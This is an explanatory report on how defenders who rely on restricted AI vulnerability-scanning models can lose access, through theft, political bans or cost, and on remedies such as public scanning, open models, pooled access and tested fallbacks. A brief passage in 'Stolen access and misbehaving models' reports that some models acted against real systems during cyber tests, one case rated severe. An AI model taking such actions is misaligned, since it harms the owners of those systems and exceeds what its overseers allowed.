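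Studies differ on how much models vary in which flaws they can repair. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws and found only two that exactly one model could fix. Of the 98 flaws that at least one model repaired in *PATCHEVAL* (2025), 15 were repaired by exactly one model and only five by all of them. The first study gave the models one attempt, and 41 of its 56 flaws were artificial ones that most models failed to fix, which left little room for the models to differ.

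The results suggest that if two AI scanners each miss 20% of vulnerabilities, the share both miss is more than the 4% expected if their misses were independent, but less than the 20% expected if they missed the same ones. Nobody has measured this share for restricted models. In August, AISLE found six vulnerabilities in curl shortly after Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools had found none, which shows that strong tools can still miss different things.

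If better models do make more similar mistakes, some of the benefit of using several will disappear as they improve. But better models also make fewer mistakes, so this loss matters less. Two scanners that both miss the same 5% of flaws do almost as well together as two that each miss 20% independently, which together miss 4%.

### Stolen access and misbehaving models

A provider that serves many defenders is also an attractive target. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group got into Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the access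 affected its core systems.

The group reportedly still had access about two weeks after the launch, so it apparently went unnoticed for some time. Because the access came through a supplier, Anthropic also has to worry about more than the members it approves.

Misuse by a few people can cause everyone else to lose access to a tool. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, former Defense Department official Matthew Ferren lists unauthorized access to restricted models as one of two developments that reportedly led to the June suspension. He doesn't identify the people involved, who could have been this group or the telecom company whose suspected ties to China worried officials.

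Models can also do harm without an intruder. In 2026, some did so by acting against real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic called one of these cases severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

### Failure by politics

A government can stop a whole group of defenders from using a tool that still works. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk reported that this label bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. A contractor that had built its security scanning around Claude would have to use something else for that work.

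The dispute began over contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in late 2025 to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

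The government relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

- On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can inspect. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the ruling a major victory.
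- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found sufficient grounds to treat further use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems as a security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quoted the ruling's phrase "ample support".

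The rulings concern separate designations, so both can stand, and the Pentagon's restriction on contractors stays in force despite Anthropic's win in San Francisco. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favored the president's side in three major cases since 2018. Contractors planning next year's security work therefore can't know whether the restriction will still apply.

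The dispute also provides some evidence that even a customer with the Pentagon's budget and bargaining power found Claude hard to give up. Hegseth's department kept negotiating for a contract immediately after the ban, although he had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. Judge Lin took these talks as a sign that officials didn't believe Anthropic would sabotage its models.

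### Failure by money

Free access depends on the providers' willingness to pay for it. Ferren warned in June that AI companies hoping to go public may find their duties to shareholders limit what they can spend on cyber defense. He expects this conflict to arise when the cost of access cuts into profit, and wants the government to provide targeted funding then.

This is a prediction, and Ferren gives no figures for what free access costs the companies. Shareholders may also like the programs, since credits attract customers who later pay, and a credit costs the provider less than its face value if the provider charges more than the model costs to run. The companies therefore have the least financial reason to keep funding volunteer maintainers and small charity hospitals that will never become paying customers. These users would probably lose free access first, and all at once, because one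 company's budget pays for all of them.

Cost alone wouldn't stop most small projects from scanning, even if they lost free credits. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, one run over about 150 files cost roughly $108 with GPT-5.5. The cheaper model GLM-5.3-Flash found more flaws per run, at about five cents each at list prices.

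## Ways to reduce dependence and what each costs

A defender that relies on a restricted model can try to make itself less likely to lose access, or limit the harm if it does. Clear access rules make loss less likely. Shared scanning, open models, tested fallbacks and public money for repairs mostly limit the harm, and pooled access for groups of states does some of both.

### Published criteria, notice and appeal

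Under this remedy, a provider publishes its grounds for admitting and removing defenders, warns members before ending their access, and gives anyone it refuses written reasons and a second reviewer. A government that restricts a model tells the model's users what would end the restriction. Defenders still need the model as much as before, but they can plan around known rules, which they can't do when access ends without notice.

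Little of this existed by December 2026. Anthropic publishes its requirements but describes no appeal. The US government publishes less. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had not released its framework for advanced AI models by mid-October. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments, so a European cyber agency couldn't tell whether its application had any chance. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products "can be suspended with little warning".

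Matthew Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the AI companies and the government to decide together when to restrict a model's abilities, and to do it "transparently and consistently, not through reactive directives".

Advance notice and detailed criteria could also help people misuse the models. A thief with a stolen login would use a 30-day warning to search as much code as possible, and very detailed criteria would tell a front company which documents to forge. A provider can cut off a suspected thief immediately and explain later, but it can safely give a month's notice to a member who loses access because the provider changed its rules. It can also publish who qualifies, as American export law already does for security tools, while keeping its methods for detecting misuse secret.

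It is also unclear how much protection the checks provide. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, graded the evidence for 15 ways of coping with AI systems that find flaws. They rated the evidence for access controls on models as weak because nobody had measured whether identity checks reduce misuse. The checks may well work, but a provider that mistakenly turns away an honest hospital can't point to a measured benefit that justifies the error.

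### Scanning as a public service

Google's OSS-Fuzz gives open-source projects the results of a large testing system that they don't have to run. It uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program random or altered input until something goes wrong. The process has four steps:

1. A project supplies instructions for building its software and small test programs, called harnesses, that pass input to particular functions.
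2. OSS-Fuzz builds the project, normally once a day, and runs the harnesses on many machines.
3. When a harness crashes, the maintainers get a report with the input that caused it.
4. The report becomes public after a fix or after 90 days, and security flaws go into a public database.

*Raise or Check?* (2026) counts 1,320 projects in OSS-Fuzz as of August 2025. Their maintainers never needed a provider's approval to use a model, and Anthropic built its OSS Scanner on the same idea. A similar initiative, Patch the Planet, covers 70 codebases, according to the security company Trail of Bits. Maintainers who use these services no longer depend on getting approval, but they do depend on whoever runs the service, and Google and Anthropic could close theirs. Ferren wants the US government to help test widely used open-source projects and industrial control systems, which he thinks get too little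 attention.

Lbath and colleagues compared how often projects fix the flaws that different programs report:

| Program | How reports reach the project | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, 2021 | As part of the project's own work | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent, October 2026 | A few selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel, 2019–2023 | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
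| Patch the Planet, November 2026 | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after an outside firm's review, November 2026 | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, November 2026 | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot both find flaws by fuzzing, but projects fix OSS-Fuzz's reports almost three times as often. One likely reason is that OSS-Fuzz projects chose to join and wrote the harnesses themselves. Lbath and colleagues caution that the two programs also differ in the software they test and in the severity and age of the flaws, so how a report arrives can't explain the whole gap.

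Joining a public fuzzing service takes work because someone has to write the harnesses. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes an AI system that writes them. The researchers ran it on 23 projects for about $800 in model use, and it produced 42 bug reports. In the 12 projects that the researchers' sponsor had requested or whose maintainers worked with them, maintainers fixed the bugs in 16 of 24 reports. In the other 11 projects, they fixed the bugs in 4 of 18, and 11 reports had no answer yet. The researchers attribute most of the difference to how quickly maintainers respond. A public service could encourage quick responses by agreeing on the work with maintainers first.

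A scanning service can also publish flaws that nobody has fixed. *ARVO* (2026) used only OSS-Fuzz's public records, which include the inputs that trigger each bug, and found more than 300 bugs that projects may never have fixed. Attackers can read the same records. Supporters of a publication deadline can reply that projects have less reason to hurry without one, and that people who package the software for others can act on a public report even if the software's maintainer has disappeared. A service could reduce the danger by sending a tested fix with each report and withholding the triggering input for projects with no active maintainer.

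### Open models and the tools from the AI Cyber Challenge

Defenders can use an open-weight model without a provider's approval, but they also need software that chooses which code to read, tests suspected flaws and checks repairs. Much of the best free software of this kind came out of a government competition.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 tasks. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for commercial AI models. By the organizers' own count, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average. The rules required finalists to publish their systems, according to the winning team's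 report, *ATLANTIS* (2025).

For months, hardly anyone outside the teams could run the published code. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organizers had shut down after the final. The researchers moved the system's three bug-finding parts to a framework that runs on one computer. Each part took between one and a little over four working days to move. With a $50 limit on model use per campaign, the system found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them high severity. The Open Source Security Foundation adopted the framework in April 2026, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026).

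Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that FuzzingBrain, another finalist, later found 62 flaws in 26 real software projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. A newer version found 36 of 40 flaws from the competition for $1,786 in total, according to *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026). Its developers had already competed on those flaws, so the 62 found in real software are better evidence of what a project could expect.

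However, most of these tools still depend on closed models. In the final, about 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and only one team used an open model it had trained further. Chin and colleagues ran their tests with Claude and GPT-4o. If both companies cut off a user of the framework, they would still have the code but would need another model to make it work.

Open-weight models can now do much of the work of finding and repairing software flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a scanner running on DeepSeek V4 Pro whose reports on one company's code were correct 94.5% of the time. In a test on real flaws, DeepSeek V4 Flash repaired 80%, compared with 81% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

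A much smaller model can help too if conventional software does most of the searching. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, first used ordinary programs to pick out suspicious code, such as a function that lacks a safety check that an earlier fix had added to a similar function. A small open-weight model then scored each function so that reviewers could start with the most promising. The model performed poorly by itself, scoring a flawed function above the repaired version only about 56% of the time. Even so, three desktop-class machines searched more than 4,000 projects, and the campaign confirmed 187 memory flaws, 160 of them high or critical in severity. Only the search was cheap, because checking the results took stronger AI agents and people. For comparison, the paper cites OpenAI's figure of about $1.2 million to find and patch 948 flaws in the Linux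 kernel with a specialized frontier model, or $1,280 each.

Attackers can download open models too, so a hospital that runs GLM-5.3 gives them nothing new. A company that publishes a stronger model than any open model now available does help attackers, at least until another open model catches up, so the argument for restriction still applies to that decision.

Lbath and colleagues advise defenders to assume that attackers already have such abilities. They found no sign yet that attacks are coming sooner. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median time between a flaw's public record and the first listed attack was two to five days. But their 2026 figures only cover flaws recorded up to mid-July, and GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the data provide almost no evidence about the models that worry people most.

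In July, more than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Kelley (2026), in *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*, describes as an effort to build industry support for continued access to open models. Open tools also need skilled users. Diecks reports that people who checked 630 AI-written patches found 20% to 40% of them wrong, although all the wrong ones had passed the automated tests.

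### Pooled access for groups of states

Several governments could set up one agency that gets access to a restricted model, employs people who can judge the model's findings, and searches each member's systems on request. This would help states too small to negotiate with a provider or hire enough reviewers.

Small states could need far fewer reviewers if they shared them. Suppose ten states each have a system like the identity register discussed earlier, and each search produces 60 findings. At two to eight hours per finding, checking all 600 would take 1,200 to 4,800 hours, which is a year's work for one to three people. Without the agency, each state would have to find at least one person with those skills, who would have little to do for most of the year.

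Several governments could share access through one agency. The closest example in 2026 is the EU agency ENISA, which has access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's existing terms offer another possible route, because they let an approved firm run the model for clients and give them finished reports. A shared agency would work in much the same way, but it isn't clear that Anthropic would accept one that serves several governments. The US government might not allow it either, since Conner couldn't establish whether the American framework permits sharing with foreign governments. National response teams could also divide the work, with one specializing in hospital software and another in tax systems.

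Governments may not want to join a shared agency, because staff from other countries would see some of their most sensitive information, such as a list of weaknesses in a national identity register. The agency would also create a new shared point of failure, because one provider's refusal would cut off every member at once.

Members could keep control of their findings by having the agency's reviewers travel to them and work on the members' own machines. The agency could avoid the shared failure by also training its reviewers on open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw. Chatham House may be right that middle powers are stronger together, but a new agency should expect to spend longer on negotiations than on its first searches, since ENISA waited about three months.

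### Several providers and a tested fallback

Defenders can also avoid building their work around one model. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders "cannot safely depend on a small number of frontier providers", and recommend combining several kinds of models with fuzzing and other conventional analysis. Using a mix reduces lock-in and shortens the interruption if a provider becomes unavailable.

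Switching providers is technically easy with the right software. In Chin and colleagues' framework, a tool requests a model by a nickname and a settings file determines which company's model is used, so changing providers means editing that file. The model's instructions then need retuning, so defenders have to test a fallback regularly. This testing accounts for most of the cost.

In an illustrative estimate, two engineers spend two days each quarter running the fallback model on code that their main model has already searched, comparing the results and adjusting the instructions. That takes 128 hours a year, or $12,800 at $100 an hour. Using the model adds less than $500 a year if each test covers about 150 files and costs the $108 that Galea Curmi and Wilde paid with GPT-5.5. Almost all of the cost is staff time. This is a small expense for a bank, but 16 working days a year is a lot for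 a two-person security team.

Defenders could spend less on testing if they didn't all have to repeat it. Ferren proposes that the federal government set benchmarks for AI security tools, so that customers can choose based on verifiable performance. Defenders could also save work by keeping results in a form that any tool can use. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent that writes down rules the code must always obey and stores them with the project, so they remain available if someone changes models. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its developers offer it as an alternative for people who can't get Mythos.

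A second provider may not help if the same government restricts both, as the US government did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in June. At least one fallback should therefore be a downloaded model running on the defender's own machines, alongside ordinary fuzzers. This setup would probably miss some of the subtlest flaws, but defenders could continue most of their searching, sorting and patching during an 18-day suspension.

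### Public money for checking and repair

Governments could pay people to check AI-written reports and write the fixes. Open-source projects would then depend less on the providers' generosity, and everyone who uses the software would benefit.

Pesoli and colleagues' breakdown of costs helps to show where the money would do the most good. In simplified form:

cost per fix = (generating + checking + patching + maintainers' review) / number of genuine vulnerabilities

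Suppose a scan costs $2,000 and produces 100 candidates, 20 of which are real flaws, and that everyone's time costs $150 an hour. Checking takes an hour per candidate ($15,000), preparing a patch takes four hours per real flaw ($12,000), and the maintainer's review takes two ($6,000). The total is $35,000, or $1,750 per fix. Free model credits would reduce this by only $100. A grant that paid for checking and patching would cover $1,350 per fix and leave the maintainer with two hours of review per flaw. A more accurate model that found the same 20 flaws among only 25 candidates would lower the cost to about $1,190 per fix.

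Trail of Bits publishes counts for Patch the Planet. At one point the initiative had made 2,036 reports. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 fixes were waiting, so 69% of the proposed fixes had been merged. The remaining 1,357 reports, some of which reviewers had closed, had no proposed fix. The easiest flaws probably got fixes first, so maintainers might merge a smaller share of fixes for the rest.

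Public money has paid for this work on a small scale. The systems in DARPA's final also reported apparent flaws that the organizers had not planted. Woeste, who works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, says her organization hired the security firm Ada Logics to check them before any maintainer heard about them. The firm reproduced 27. Some were harmless under the project's own rules, other changes had already removed some, and OSS-Fuzz had already reported one that nobody had fixed. Ada Logics did this sorting instead of the volunteers. Woeste credits DARPA and ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, with sponsoring the work.

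Ferren proposes federal funding to maintain access to models. Lbath and colleagues would instead have funders pay for review, patches and backports (fixes for older versions) before paying to find more flaws, though they label this a deduction that hasn't been tested against the records. Public funders could also pay projects to use programming languages that prevent common memory errors. This is the only one of the 15 measures for which Lbath and colleagues rated the evidence strong. Memory errors fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android in 2019 to under 20% in 2025.

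Taxpayers could fairly object to fixing software for some of the world's richest companies, which mostly don't pay for the repairs themselves, as curl's maintainers found in July. But hospitals and governments run the same code and would benefit too, and a government could recover some of the money by charging large software vendors. Public funding can also stop suddenly, as it nearly did for the CVE program in April 2025, so a repair fund would need a protected budget for several years.

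### Comparing the six remedies

Nobody has measured these remedies against one another, so the ratings in the table are rough judgments.

| Remedy | Speed | Cost | Added misuse risk | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria, notice and appeal | Weeks for a provider, years for a law | Low, mostly staff time | Low if providers can still act at once against suspected misuse | Eligible applicants refused by mistake, and foreign defenders |
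| Public scanning | Weeks to join a service, a year or more to build one | Moderate | Moderate, because the service stores unfixed flaws | Open-source projects with time to make repairs |
| Open models and tools | Days | Low, but needs skilled staff | None from using a published model, high from publishing a stronger one | Defenders without approval |
| Pooled access | Months or years | Moderate, shared among members | Low to moderate, since more people see each state's flaws | Small states |
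| Several providers and a tested fallback | Weeks | About $13,000 a year in the example | Very low | Organizations with security staff, and their clients |
| Public money for repair | At least one budget cycle | Millions of dollars a year | Very low | Volunteer projects and everyone who uses their code |

A volunteer who maintains a small software library for five hours a week could join a public scanning program quickly, but handling 20 reports at two to eight hours each would take up all of that time for 8 to 32 weeks. An open model would create the same problem, and a right of appeal wouldn't help a volunteer who has never applied for access. If a paid reviewer checked the reports first and sent tested patches that each needed half an hour of the volunteer's time, the same 20 flaws would take two weeks. Public money for repair is the best remedy in this case, and scanning becomes worthwhile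 once that help exists.

A network of twelve hospitals can't repair most of its software itself because vendors write it, and a security firm that uses a restricted model watches its systems. At worst, the firm would lose access to the model during a ransomware attack. The network's best remedy is a contract that requires the firm to keep a second provider and a downloaded model ready, and to show the results of its quarterly tests. If the firm passed on the whole cost of testing, each hospital would pay about $1,100 a year. The hospitals should also install fixes faster, which doesn't require a model. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025.

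The small state with an eight-person cyber agency, from the earlier example, mainly needs to search its identity register for flaws, and an open-weight model is the best place to start. The agency can begin within days, the code never leaves the country, and no foreign government can end the work. A second commercial provider might refuse the state for the same reasons as the first, and funding for open-source repairs wouldn't cover the register. The agency's main shortage is reviewers, so the next step would be to share some with neighboring states, which could then apply for a restricted model together. Applying is still worthwhile because the open model will probably miss the subtlest flaws in the register, and no other defender will look for them.
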